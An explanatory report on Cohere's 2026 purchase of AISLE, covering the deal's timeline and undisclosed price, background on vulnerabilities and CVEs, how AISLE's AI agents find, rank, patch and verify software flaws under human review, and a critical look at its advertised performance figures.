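# Cohere's purchase of AISLE, a company that finds software vulnerabilities with AI

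## What did Cohere announce on 15 October 2026?

On 15 October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer of artificial intelligence (AI), announced that it intended to buy AISLE, a company based in San Francisco and Prague. AISLE has built an AI system that searches software for security flaws and helps to repair them. The two companies had signed a letter of intent, which comes before the final contract. Cohere did not immediately give the deal's price, structure or expected closing date, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026). Cohere announced on 13 November that it had completed the purchase.

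### The two companies

Cohere is based in Toronto. Aidan Gomez, its chief executive, founded it in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The company sells language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, and a workplace platform named North, where organisations can set up AI agents to do tasks for their staff. Its customers are companies and governments, particularly those with strict rules about their data. In a funding announcement two weeks after the AISLE news, Cohere (2026) said it provides "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments", a phrase explained below.

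AISLE is far smaller, with about 50 full-time employees at the time of the announcement, according to *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (BetaKit, 2026). Ondřej Vlček, who used to run the Czech antivirus company Avast, founded AISLE in 2024 with Jaya Baloo and Stanislav Fort.

Vlček wrote on LinkedIn that talks with Cohere started during work with a customer, and that the two teams gradually found that their technologies fitted together. Brejlová reported the post in *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*, on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz.

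### Bugs, vulnerabilities and zero-days

UK Government Security's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* defines a bug as "an error or flaw in software code". Most bugs are only a nuisance, such as a shop's website printing the wrong delivery date. But if the website lets one customer open another customer's orders, someone could use the flaw to do harm, which makes it a vulnerability. The distinction is not always clear. A crash that wastes an afternoon on a home computer could be serious on a hospital's server if a stranger can trigger it at will, so competent people can disagree about whether a flaw is a vulnerability.

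Vulnerabilities are also common. *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), starts from the premise that every system contains some. The NCSC accepts that many are complex and hard to avoid, and reserves "unforgivable" for those that are trivial to find and keep recurring. Finding just any vulnerability is therefore a small achievement. How impressive a find is depends on the flaw, the software, and how many capable people had already looked there.

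A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers did not know about before someone reported or exploited it, so they had zero days to prepare a fix. News stories often use the term only for flaws that criminals or spies are already exploiting. In its October press release, Cohere used "real-world zero-day vulnerabilities" to mean flaws that AISLE had found and the maintainers then reviewed. The term does not imply that anyone had used these flaws in an attack.

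Heartbleed, a famous case from 2014, illustrates these terms. It was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a free software library that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt their connections. It let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years before researchers reported it. Until then it was, as far as the maintainers knew, an undiscovered vulnerability, even though anyone could read the code.

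### CVE identifiers

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an introduction from the US standards agency, describes the CVE programme as a "dictionary or glossary" of vulnerabilities in specific pieces of software. Each identifier refers to one vulnerability, which the CVE Program says lets different parties share information and know that they are talking about the same thing. An identifier gives the year, then a serial number. PentesterLab's *CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)* uses CVE-2014-0160, the identifier for Heartbleed, as an example.

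The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* describes how a vulnerability gets an identifier. After someone discovers a potential vulnerability, a CVE numbering authority (CNA), which is an organisation authorised to issue identifiers, assigns a number and adds a short description and references. The programme's secretariat then posts the record on its website. A CNA can also reserve a number early and withhold the details until the flaw becomes public, which gives the maintainers time to prepare a fix.

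A CVE identifier doesn't indicate how serious a flaw is, which matters when reading claims about AISLE. A flaw that could hardly hurt anyone gets the same kind of identifier as Heartbleed, and severity scores are assigned separately. People in the security industry also use "CVE" loosely to mean the vulnerability itself. Cohere did this in its release when it credited AISLE with more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities and with 18 of the 24 "CVEs" in a recent version of curl. The CVE Program marks the abbreviation on its own as ambiguous in its glossary, since it can mean the identifier, the record, the whole list or the programme.

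### Open-source software and its maintainers

OpenSSL and curl, the two programs Cohere named in its release, are open source, so anyone may read their source code, copy it and build it into a product. curl moves data between computers. An app that fetches a weather forecast or a device that downloads its own updates may well use it. The maintainers of an open-source project read incoming reports, decide whether each one describes a real vulnerability, write a fix or accept someone else's, and publish a new version. Many widely used projects have a small group of maintainers, some of whom are volunteers.

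One flaw in such a project reaches many products because hardly anyone writes these parts from scratch. Developers building a bank's mobile app use an existing encryption library, and so do the makers of routers, televisions and cars. If that library contains a vulnerability, every product that uses it may contain it too, even if the product's owner has never heard of the library.

Fixes reach users by the same route, but more slowly. The maintainers publish a corrected version, each manufacturer has to add it to its product, and then each customer has to install the update. A device that nobody updates keeps the flaw for as long as it runs. This is one reason to find vulnerabilities early, and one reason why finding them in OpenSSL or curl is better advertising for a security company than finding the same number in obscure programs.

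### From letter of intent to closing

Companies usually buy one another in three stages. First, in a letter of intent, the buyer and seller state that they intend to make a deal and often outline its main terms. The buyer's lawyers and accountants then review the seller's contracts, finances and legal disputes, and the two sides negotiate the final contract, called the definitive agreement. That contract normally sets conditions, such as approval from competition authorities, and ownership passes only at the closing, after the parties have met or waived them.

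A letter of intent usually does not oblige either side to complete the sale, and either can normally withdraw if the examination turns up a problem or they cannot agree on a price. Some of its clauses typically do bind. The parties commonly promise to keep each other's information confidential, and the seller often promises not to negotiate with rival buyers for a set period. They may also agree on who pays which costs and which country's law applies. Courts look at the letter's wording and how the parties behaved, rather than its title, to decide what is binding, and a carelessly drafted letter can bind the parties to more than they expected. Cohere did not say in its announcement which of these clauses its letter with AISLE contained.

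Cohere described the deal as tentative in some parts of its October release and as settled in others. It wrote of a "proposed agreement" and said that AISLE "would deepen" its presence in Europe, but further down it wrote that AISLE's team "is joining Cohere" and that the founders "will become" senior managers. The headline could also be taken to mean that Cohere had already bought AISLE, which did not happen until about four weeks later.

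Cohere's merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha was further along at that point, as the two companies had signed an agreement but still needed regulatory approval. The wording about this deal was also inconsistent. Cohere called the relationship a "partnership" in the release on its website, while the copy carried by the distribution service WebWire listed Aleph Alpha as one of Cohere's "acquisitions".

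### Sovereign AI and air-gapped systems

Cohere presented the purchase as a step towards "the world's leading sovereign AI platform". Sovereign AI is AI that a government or company can run using infrastructure and data under its own control. In its November announcement, Cohere described this as customers keeping ownership of their "data, infrastructure, and operations" while using advanced AI.

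A health ministry might want a language model to summarise patient files. If it uses an ordinary online service, the files go to the provider's computers, which may be in another country and under that country's laws. The provider can also change the model, raise the price or end the service. If the ministry instead runs the model on machines that it controls, the files stay on those machines and nobody outside can switch the system off, but the ministry needs the hardware and staff to run it.

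This control comes in degrees. Cohere offers to install its systems in a private cloud, which is computing capacity that a provider sets apart for one customer, or on the customer's own premises. The strictest arrangement is an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks. A defence ministry might keep classified documents on such a system, and the operator of a power station might isolate the computers that control its turbines. Staff have to carry in every update on a disk or other physical medium. An AI tool that sends questions to a model on the internet cannot work there, so the whole model has to run inside the system.

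None of this removes flaws from the software. An air-gapped computer may still run a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, and the isolation that keeps attackers out also tends to delay the fix. In October, Cohere itself argued that securing the software underneath AI systems was becoming as important as control over the AI. Cohere is also one of the companies that use "sovereign" as a marketing term. A customer that runs Cohere's models on its own machines still depends on Cohere for new versions.

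### What Cohere promised

Cohere said it would create Cohere Cyber, which it described as a global cybersecurity business. Vlček, one of AISLE's three founders, would head it as senior vice president. The other two founders would take posts outside the new business. Baloo would become Cohere's chief information security officer, responsible for security across the company, and Fort would become vice president for AI security, in the group that researches and trains Cohere's core models. Brejlová quotes a statement from AISLE saying that Fort would work with Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere and its chief technology officer, to link security research to the training of those models.

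An AISLE spokesperson told BetaKit that all of the roughly 50 full-time employees would join Cohere, but Brejlová wrote that most of the team would.

Cohere also promised "a substantial long-term investment" in Prague. It said AISLE's headquarters there would become Cohere's Prague office, and the city would be Cohere's global centre for AI cybersecurity and autonomous security systems. Cohere gave no sum, number of jobs or date, so little of the promise can be checked beyond whether it keeps and expands an office in the city.

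For customers, Cohere listed improvements that it expected from combining the two companies:

- better security and threat detection for businesses and public bodies
- closer monitoring and governance of AI agents
- stronger protection for sensitive data and critical systems
- support for secure installation in private clouds, on customers' premises and in air-gapped environments
- AI systems that can identify emerging threats, rank them and respond to them

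Much of this is quite different from what AISLE was known for, which was finding unknown flaws in software. Monitoring AI agents and detecting network intruders are different jobs, although some of the same expertise would help. The plan closest to AISLE's work appears near the end of the release, where Cohere said it aimed to make finding, checking and fixing vulnerabilities a continuous process. Cohere did not give a product, price or launch date for any of these plans.

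## Did the purchase go through, and on what terms?

The purchase went through. AISLE announced on 10 November 2026 that Cohere had bought it, and Cohere confirmed this three days later. The companies have not published the price, and no source gives the date ownership legally passed.

### The dates

Cohere and AISLE announced their letter of intent on 15 October. On 10 November, AISLE wrote in a blog post titled "Goodbye AISLE, Hello Cohere Cyber" that Cohere had "formally acquired" the company, and that "from today" it would serve its customers as Cohere Cyber. Vlček also announced the acquisition on LinkedIn, as Brejlová reported in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle*.

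Cohere announced the purchase on Friday 13 November, three days after AISLE did. It announced a second purchase, of the code-review company cubic, at the same time, which may explain the delay.

Both November dates are announcement dates. AISLE's wording implies that the deal closed on or before 10 November, but "from today" refers to the name the company uses with customers, which may have changed days after the sale closed. The published record shows only that ownership changed between mid-October and 10 November.

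None of the coverage reports when the companies signed the definitive agreement. Brejlová called the October document preliminary at the time, but in November she described it as an agreement to buy. The companies presumably signed the definitive agreement during those four weeks, perhaps on the day of the closing, which is common when one private company buys another.

Cohere's use of the word "completed" calls for some caution. In the November post, Cohere counted Aleph Alpha among its four "completed" transactions for the year. On the same day, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit described the Aleph Alpha merger as still in the final stages of completion, in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). This matters less for AISLE, because the seller announced the sale before Cohere did, and in plainer terms.

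### The price

Cohere did not reveal the deal's value or structure in October, and BetaKit reported in November that it still had not disclosed the financial terms. This is normal for a private company, which has no stock-market investors to whom it must report what it paid.

A deal's structure is how the buyer pays and what exactly it buys. Cohere may have paid in cash, its own shares or both. Buyers of young technology companies often hold back part of the price until the founders have stayed for some years or the business has met targets. Cohere's shares do not trade on an exchange, so if they were part of the payment, people who had read the contract could still disagree about what the deal was worth.

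Two Czech publications have nevertheless suggested a value in the billions. The day after the October announcement, the tabloid Blesk published *Vlčkův startup má přejít ke Cohere. Ve hře jsou miliardy* ("Vlček's startup is to go to Cohere. Billions are at stake") (Selix, 2026). The figure is a guess, since the summary under the headline says only that the value "may" run to billions but is not yet known.

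The business daily Hospodářské noviny was firmer in an interview with Vlček by Mareš (2026), *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje*, published on 19 November. In the introduction, Mareš called the sale "miliardová", an adjective that Czech speakers use for anything from one billion to many billions. He gave no figure or source for the description there. He may have relied on knowledge of the deal, industry talk or earlier articles.

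Neither publication specified a currency, but a Czech reader would assume crowns. For the exchange rate, a report by the Czech news agency ČTK is convenient: in Hospodářské noviny's *Nové angažmá Ondřeje Vlčka* (2026), the agency converted 20 billion dollars into 434.3 billion crowns, or about 21.7 crowns to the dollar. At that rate:

| Price in crowns | Approximate price in dollars |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | $46 million |
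| 5 billion | $230 million |
| 10 billion | $460 million |
| 21.7 billion | $1 billion |

These conversions use round numbers to show how wide a range the Czech word covers. If the Czech publications are right, the price is most likely between the high tens and the hundreds of millions of dollars. This estimate rests on an adjective that the publications don't explain, and neither Cohere nor AISLE has confirmed it.

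It is also unclear who received the money. The three founders sold the company, but they were not its only backers. CzechTrade, the Czech government's export agency, reported at AISLE's launch that several well-known technology investors had put in their own money (*Czech Millionaire Ondřej Vlček Launches New Global Cybersecurity Venture Aisle*, 2025). According to a photo caption in the Mareš interview, AISLE's employees will also profit from the sale. That suggests they held shares or options, or that Cohere offered them payments to stay.

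### Regulatory review

No source reports that a Czech, EU or US authority reviewed the purchase. Cohere mentioned no approvals or other conditions in its 15 October announcement. BetaKit reported the same day that the Aleph Alpha deal was subject to regulatory approvals, but mentioned no such condition for the AISLE purchase.

The speed of the deal supports the same conclusion. The AISLE purchase took about four weeks from the announcement of the letter of intent. By comparison, Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha in April and had not quite finished that merger by mid-November.

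However, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no authority was involved. EU merger rules mostly apply to companies with hundreds of millions of euros in European sales, and a firm of 50 people that launched its product a year earlier is very unlikely to sell that much. In the United States, the duty to notify depends largely on the deal's value, with a threshold of roughly $130 million (a little under three billion crowns). A price in the upper part of the Czech range could therefore have required a filing. US authorities generally keep such filings confidential, so a routine one would leave little public trace.

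Governments can also review foreign purchases of sensitive technology on security grounds. A system that finds unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software could count as sensitive, and the sale involved a Canadian buyer, a Czech engineering centre and a company that ČTK describes as American. Nobody has reported a security review of this sale.

### Why the founders sold

The headline of the Mareš interview translates as "We didn't want to sell it right away, but this chance won't come again". When Mareš asked what had changed, Vlček said that he did not quite see the sale as an exit, since he was not leaving, and that the team could now do everything on a larger scale inside a larger company.

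He had given much the same reason in October. Brejlová reported that in the LinkedIn post announcing the letter of intent, he described AISLE's mission as protecting democratic societies from cyberattacks that use AI, and argued that joining Cohere would let the team pursue it on a much larger scale. When the deal closed, he wrote of ending one chapter and opening another "with even greater ambitions". He also said he was especially pleased by what the sale meant for the Czech technology sector.

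On 22 October 2025, just after AISLE came out of secrecy, Hospodářské noviny ran an interview with Vlček under the headline "I don't doubt that we'll be a unicorn", meaning a privately held young company worth more than a billion dollars. Mareš recalled that confidence in the introduction to the new interview and added that, a year later, things had turned out differently.

Whether the forecast failed depends partly on the missing price. AISLE can no longer become a unicorn as an independent company, but it could in principle have been worth a billion dollars (about 21.7 billion crowns) when Cohere bought it. Mareš would hardly have contrasted the sale with the forecast if he had believed the price was that high, so AISLE probably sold for less, though this is an inference from how one journalist framed the story.

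Vlček's explanation is plausible, though perhaps incomplete. AISLE had about 50 people, and large companies and governments are often reluctant to give a supplier of that size access to their source code. Cohere already sells to such customers and has staff who handle their security and legal requirements.

But a wish for scale doesn't by itself explain the sale, since AISLE could have stayed independent and raised more money or sold its product through Cohere as a partner. The claim that the chance would not recur addresses the timing, and the circumstances give it some support. Cohere was forming a larger group with Aleph Alpha and had secured most of a large funding round. A small company that joins such a group early can hope for more influence, and perhaps a better price, than one that joins later.

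Vlček also had reasons to describe the sale favourably. By the time of the interview he was a senior vice president at Cohere, with customers to keep and engineers to recruit. A commercial worry, such as competition from AI developers with far more money, may also have contributed to the sale, but it is not among the reasons reported here and there is no direct evidence for it.

### What passed to Cohere

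The staff transfer is the best-documented part of the deal. BetaKit reported in November that AISLE's 50-person team was joining a workforce of more than 800, so the purchase made Cohere about 6% larger. According to the ČTK report in Hospodářské noviny, Cohere told Reuters in October that all of AISLE's staff would move. AISLE's spokesperson said the same at the time. Statements from both companies are stronger evidence than Brejlová's "most".

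Where these people will work inside Cohere is less certain. In a summary above the ČTK story, e15's *Bývalý šéf Avastu Ondřej Vlček prodává svůj AI start-up* reported that all 50 would join the new cybersecurity division. That cannot be exactly right, because two of the founders took posts outside it. Brejlová pointed out that when the deal closed, Vlček did not say how many people Cohere Cyber would employ.

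AISLE's employees don't all work in Prague. The company had about 40 people when it launched in October 2025 and added only about ten in the year before the sale. CzechTrade described the original 40 as spread across the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Poland, with the company based in Prague. The promises about Prague don't settle whether employees in other countries will stay where they are, move or work remotely.

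Cohere took over the Prague headquarters, which includes an engineering centre. Its November announcement, made after the deal closed, repeated the October promise of investment in the city in almost the same words and added no detail.

The purchase also included AISLE's products, which have so far kept their names. After the post of 10 November, AISLE's website still offered the AISLE Enterprise Platform, which searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, and AISLE Snapshot, a one-off audit. Customers could use both products in the cloud or on their own isolated machines.

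Customers could also choose which AI model the product ran on, and the website still advertised this choice after the sale. The offer may become awkward because Cohere sells its own models and would presumably prefer customers to use them. A bank that has already approved another developer's model for work on its code would need a new round of security checks if it were forced to switch.

AISLE's website carries testimonials from staff at several customers. The head of security at Bose Professional, which makes audio equipment, wrote that the company "chose AISLE" to give its own customers a more secure product. Other testimonials come from the sports-results service Livesport and the software companies Productboard and Ataccama, all three with Czech roots. This fits CzechTrade's account of the launch, in which several international companies of Czech origin were among the first to test the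 product and help refine it.

A testimonial shows that somebody used the product and liked it, but the seller chooses which ones to publish, and they don't usually show how much a customer pays or how long it has signed up for. Coverage of the deal gives no customer count or revenue figure, so it is hard to tell whether Cohere bought an established business or mainly a team and its technology. AISLE's size and age suggest it was mainly the team and technology.

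Existing customers now deal with Cohere Cyber, but the effect on their contracts depends on the deal's undisclosed structure. If Cohere bought AISLE's shares, the contracts would normally stay with the same legal company under a new owner, and most customers would not have to do anything. If it instead bought the product and other assets, it would have had to transfer each contract, and some customers could have refused. AISLE said that Cohere had acquired the company itself, which fits a share purchase better than an asset purchase.

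## What is AISLE, and how does it say its system works?

AISLE became known for discovering vulnerabilities, but its founders first set out to repair the ones that security teams already knew about. In Josh Bressers's (2026) podcast episode *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*, Baloo said the original idea was to use AI to shorten the time between learning of a vulnerability and fixing it. In that time, a company's staff have to confirm that the flaw is real, agree on a repair and make sure the repair breaks nothing else.

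Baloo often complained about scanners, programs that search code for possible flaws, and Fort proposed building a better one. Baloo objected that security chiefs already had more warnings than they could handle. Fort built the scanner anyway, and Baloo says it raised fewer false alarms and found flaws that everyone else's tools had missed.

### The launch

BetaKit says AISLE was founded in 2024, while Brejlová wrote that it officially began in 2025, after a year of secret work. Both can be right if the founders started work in 2024 and announced the company the next year. CzechTrade says the product was developed in secret for "nearly a year," which suggests that work began in late 2024.

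AISLE (2025) introduced itself in a press release dated 16 October 2025, although the company's newsroom lists it under the previous day.

At the launch, Vlček presented the product mainly as a way to clear backlogs. In *Accelerating to Zero*, a post on the company's blog, he wrote that researchers had found more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities in 2024. He said organisations took 45 days on average to fix even the critical ones, while attackers needed only five days to start exploiting them.

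### Founders and backers

Vlček rose from intern to chief executive during more than two decades at Avast, according to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day*. Avast then merged with the American company NortonLifeLock in a deal that Vlček said was worth $8.6 billion, and he became president of the combined company, Gen Digital.

Baloo had been chief information security officer at the Dutch telecoms operator KPN, Avast, and the American security firm Rapid7. At AISLE, Baloo was chief operating officer and ran the company's own security.

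Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, has a doctorate from Stanford and is known for research on how attackers can fool AI models. Brejlová's *Vlčkův startup Aisle jde do evropské kybernetické infrastruktury* lists Google Brain, DeepMind, Stability AI and Anthropic among Fort's earlier employers. Anthropic developed Mythos, the model AISLE most often compares itself with.

AISLE's named backers are angel investors, meaning individuals who put their own money into young companies. In its launch release, AISLE listed four:

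- Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google
- Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at the AI company Hugging Face
- Olivier Pomel, chief executive of the software company Datadog
- Aparna Chennapragada, chief product officer at Microsoft

Vlček also named the DeepMind researcher Ian Goodfellow and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The list does not mean that Google or Microsoft invested in the company.

AISLE had not disclosed its funding or valuation when The Next Web wrote about it in June 2026. Salaries for 40 or 50 specialists probably cost several million dollars a year, so the company needed substantial funds. How much came from its founders, angel investors or customers is not public.

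### Czech or American?

Journalists disagree on AISLE's nationality. BetaKit called it a Czech firm, Brejlová a Prague startup, and ČTK an American company. AISLE issued its launch release from "San Francisco and Prague", and put Prague first in a release eleven months later.

Neither AISLE's announcements nor the coverage of the sale gives the company's country of incorporation. ČTK's description would make sense if the parent company was registered in the United States, as is common for European startups that want American investors, but the agency may have based it only on the company's San Francisco office.

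The answer matters somewhat to a firm that sells "sovereign" software, because a government buying it will want to know which country's courts can give the supplier orders. Whatever the answer, the owner has been Canadian since November.

### What AISLE sold

AISLE's main product is its enterprise platform, which works continuously. A customer connects its repositories, where its developers keep their code, and the platform examines both the existing code and each new change. It also sorts warnings from other companies' scanners, so a customer can keep the tools it already has.

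Customers who buy AISLE's system on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, pay a fixed fee for each organisation they set up and a second fee for every 100,000 lines of code they scan. They negotiate a price for scanning more than five million lines. AISLE also offers security teams at large companies a free two-week trial on their own code.

AISLE kept adding to the platform until the sale. In October 2026 it introduced a "firewall" for packages, the ready-made pieces of outside code that developers download. AISLE's *The Sovereign AI Vulnerability Management Platform* reports that on 21 October the firewall detected a password-stealing program in a new release of the LiteLLM package, three minutes after the release came out. Detecting code that is harmful on purpose is a different job from finding accidental flaws.

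Snapshot, launched in June 2026, is a single audit for a flat fee. AISLE's staff first help the customer set up a secure place to run the analysis. According to AISLE's *Find Your Vulnerabilities Before Mythos-Armed Attackers Do*, the system then searches the code and ranks what it finds, and afterwards AISLE removes all its software. AISLE wrote in its launch post that it designed Snapshot to cover at least a million lines of code an hour.

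Snapshot is an audit and does not repair anything. A customer that wants fixes has to write them or buy the larger platform, so Snapshot also works as a sales tool for the platform.

AISLE aimed Snapshot at banks, healthcare companies and others with strict rules about their data. Vlček told ITOps Times that such organisations "can't send their code to external services" but also cannot afford to wait. Both products therefore run in four kinds of places:

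| Where it runs | AI models | Contact with the outside |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE's cloud | Leading commercial models | Outside models process the customer's code |
| The customer's own cloud account | The customer's choice of commercial or custom models | AISLE delivers its software into the account |
| The customer's own machines | Custom models that AISLE recommends | The platform can fetch information about new threats from AISLE's servers |
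| An air-gapped network | Models that AISLE has adapted for security work | None, and staff carry in updates by hand |

Customers with more isolated installations have fewer models to choose from, although AISLE advertises "the AI of your choice". Developers of the leading commercial models mostly do not let customers install them, so an isolated bank has to use models that anyone can download, which AISLE has trained further for security work. These may be good enough, but The Next Web pointed out that AISLE did not say in its announcement of Snapshot whether an on-premises installation misses flaws that the cloud version would catch. AISLE advertises the same performance figures for all four arrangements.

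AISLE promises in *Find and Fix Vulnerabilities with AI, at Enterprise Scale* never to train models on customers' data. It says that outside developers' models used in the cloud run under terms that forbid keeping the data. AISLE sends an engineer to help customers install the system on their own machines.

### The work for ENISA

On 14 September 2026, a month before the Cohere announcement, AISLE (2026) announced a partnership with ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The partnership concerns a vulnerability-reporting website that ENISA runs under a new EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

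Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to use the site to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The law covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, including software. Markovic (2026) explained in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that manufacturers have 24 hours to make a first report. They must submit a fuller notice within 72 hours.

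AISLE used its AI system to review the site's code for vulnerabilities. It said it had finished the review before the first reporting deadline and would keep checking the code. ENISA gave the job of building the site to a separate group of contractors led by the technology company Uni Systems. One member of the group, the consultancy Wavestone, lists design, development and maintenance among the group's tasks.

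The site is a sensitive target because it will hold reports of flaws that attackers are already using, some of which have no fix. Anyone who broke in could learn which products were open to attack.

Brejlová reported that Vlček called the project a milestone because AISLE had used privately hosted models on site, without the code leaving the customer's environment. The project is the best public example of a demanding customer using the isolated version of the product. Brejlová did not give the price or the number of flaws found, so the report offers little help in judging how well the review worked. Brejlová also reported that AISLE had recently become a CVE numbering authority.

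### Analysis

AISLE's *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software* lists four stages: Analyze, Fix, Verify and Improve. AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out a series of steps with software tools, do most of the work in each. The main human decision comes after Verify, when a developer accepts or rejects a fix that has passed its tests.

The first stage starts from the customer's code, the outside components it uses, and information about how the parts fit together. Staff can add notes in ordinary language about what matters most. According to AISLE's *Why AI-Native Cybersecurity Is the Best Approach to Vulnerability Management*, thousands of agents work in parallel. Some pick out code worth examining, and others challenge the resulting findings to remove false alarms. The system also runs parts of the software with automatically generated inputs, a long-established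 kind of testing called fuzzing. This stage produces a list of findings, ranked by how much each could harm the customer's business.

Trizna illustrates the ranking with an example in *How AISLE Unifies Detection and Remediation at Scale*. Another company's scanner had marked a finding in a customer's application as critical because the application indirectly relied on an old component with a vulnerability from 2021. The flaw had a CVSS score of 8.1 out of 10, and a public forecasting system estimated an 85% chance that attackers would exploit it. AISLE's agents also found a working attack published online, with an explanation in Japanese.

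The agents gave the flaw a priority score of 1.5, even though those facts made it look urgent. They had traced how this application used the component and found that an attacker could reach the flaw only under unlikely conditions, in a secondary tool outside the application's core.

A security team with thousands of warnings needs this kind of sorting. But if the agents wrongly score a real danger at 1.5, it will sit near the bottom of the list, where busy people may never look. AISLE doesn't describe any step where a person must approve the ranking. Staff choose which code to connect and can read the reasons behind each score, and Trizna writes that every claim in a score can be traced to a specific piece of evidence.

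Outsiders have been able to watch this stage in open-source projects. Fort wrote in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, a post from early 2026, that AISLE's analyser reviewed proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl. OpenSSL's chief technology officer asked it to check one change that added a new encryption method. It raised six possible problems, and the maintainers decided what to do about each. A member of the OpenSSL team publicly praised one of the catches.

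### Fix

In the second stage, the agents use a finding and what they have gathered about the surrounding code to write a patch, a change that should remove the flaw. AISLE says the patches follow the customer's coding habits. It calls this perhaps the hardest part to get right, because a company's own engineers often disagree about the best repair.

Some patches are simple. In Trizna's example, the agent replaced the old component with a newer version that had no known vulnerabilities. An upgrade can break an application if the new version behaves differently, so the agent checked AISLE's collection of upgrade guides and past problems. It concluded that the customer's code did not need to change.

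The patch reaches the developers as a pull request, the standard way of proposing a change to shared code. A person reviews it and either merges it into the program or rejects it. In its AWS Marketplace entry, AISLE promises that no change is merged without explicit human approval, and the platform records who approved each one. So when AISLE calls its system "autonomous", the word applies only to the work up to the pull request.

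However, customers can set different levels of autonomy for different teams. In its public description, AISLE doesn't explain what the highest level allows or how that level fits with the promise of human approval.

### Verify

A patch can fail to remove the flaw, or remove it and break something else, so AISLE tests each one in two ways. It runs the tests that the customer's developers already use on every change, and its agents write further tests and run them in a sealed-off environment. If a patch fails, an agent revises it and tries again. Only patches that pass go to the developer.

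In its launch release, AISLE also described an "AI twin", a constantly updated model of all the customer's software in which it could simulate a change and look for side effects. The company now mentions only the tests when it describes the verification stage.

Tests catch only the problems that a person or agent thought to test for. The patch passed all the tests in the example application, but Trizna describes those tests as "humble", so this is weaker evidence than passing a large and careful set. When the agents write both the patch and some of the tests, a misunderstanding of the code could affect both. That is a good reason to keep a human reviewer at the end of the process, though reviewers may stop reading changes carefully after a long run of good patches.

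Human review also limits how fast the process can go. Even good reports create work for maintainers, and Fort warned that using AI to find far more flaws without adding maintainers could lead to burnout instead of better security.

### Improve

In the last stage, developers accept some fixes, reject others and explain why, and the agents take these responses into account when they next analyse that customer's code. For instance, if a team explains that a certain program never receives data from outside, the system could rank flaws in that program lower.

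This seems to conflict with AISLE's promise not to train models on customer data. Most likely, the platform stores the feedback as notes for that one customer and gives them to the agents along with the code, without changing the underlying model. AISLE's references to "custom context" fit this explanation, though the company doesn't say so explicitly. It has published no measurements of how much the system improves with use. Snapshot customers don't benefit from this stage, since AISLE deletes everything when the audit ends.

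### A 91% true positive rate

AISLE advertises four performance figures but publishes no method for any of them. The first is a 91% "true positive rate on real-world code".

AISLE's 91% true positive rate probably means that 91 of every 100 flaws its system reports are real. Elsewhere, AISLE gives a false positive rate of under 10%, against an industry average of about 90%, which supports this reading. In statistics, the true positive rate is the share of all real cases that a test detects, which here would mean finding 91 of every 100 vulnerabilities in a program. AISLE almost certainly isn't using that definition, because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities a real program contains.

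A tool that reports 100 flaws, of which 91 are real, scores 91% whether the program contains 100 vulnerabilities or 1,000. A buyer can use the score to judge how much effort false reports would waste, but not how many vulnerabilities the tool misses.

When it launched Snapshot, AISLE also cited a false positive rate "under 5%", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AISLE Snapshot keeps source code under enterprise control during vulnerability scanning*. In its guide to the four stages, AISLE wrote that it weeds out 95% of false positives, which is a different measure. Suppose a scanner gives 1,000 warnings and 900 are false, which matches the industry average AISLE gives. Removing 95% of the false warnings leaves 45 of them alongside 100 real ones, so 31% of the remaining warnings are still false. To reach 91% real findings in this example, the system would have to remove about 99% of the false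 warnings.

### 85% of fixes accepted

The second figure is the share of AISLE's proposed fixes that developers accept. This is a useful measure because the people who judge the fixes have to work with the resulting code. But AISLE doesn't state how many fixes or customers it counted, or whether a fix that a developer rewrote before merging counts as accepted. A high rate could also come mostly from easy cases, since developers will accept a routine upgrade of an old component more readily than a rewrite of their own code.

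OpenSSL provides a partial outside check. According to Fort, the maintainers used patches that AISLE's system had proposed for five of the twelve vulnerabilities the project fixed in January 2026, so the system can write repairs good enough for some of the most careful maintainers in open source. This doesn't confirm or refute the 85% figure, because Fort doesn't say how many of the twelve AISLE had offered patches for.

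### Four days to remediation

The third figure is an average of four days from detecting a vulnerability to fixing it, "in collaborative mode", against an "industry standard" of 135 days. Collaborative mode presumably means that people review the fixes. AISLE doesn't specify whether it counts a vulnerability as fixed when a developer merges the patch or when the corrected program is running, which can be weeks later. It is also unclear whether the average leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet, which would make it look better.

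The baseline has also changed. At the launch, Vlček cited 45 days for critical vulnerabilities, and the AWS Marketplace entry uses the same figure. Four days is about 11 times faster than 45 days and about 34 times faster than 135 days. The two baselines may come from different surveys of different kinds of flaws.

Speed of repair is still worth measuring. AISLE cites a 2025 analysis by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that in most breaches that exploited a vulnerability, a patch already existed. This is a better argument for the product's repair features than for its search for unknown flaws, which AISLE advertises most.

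### Ten times cheaper than Mythos

The fourth claim is that AISLE finds vulnerabilities ten times more cost-efficiently than Mythos. Read literally, this means that if Mythos needs $1,000 to find a vulnerability, AISLE needs $100. But the company doesn't say whether it measured cost per vulnerability or per line of code, which version of Mythos it used, or whether it counted staff time and its own fees as well as computing.

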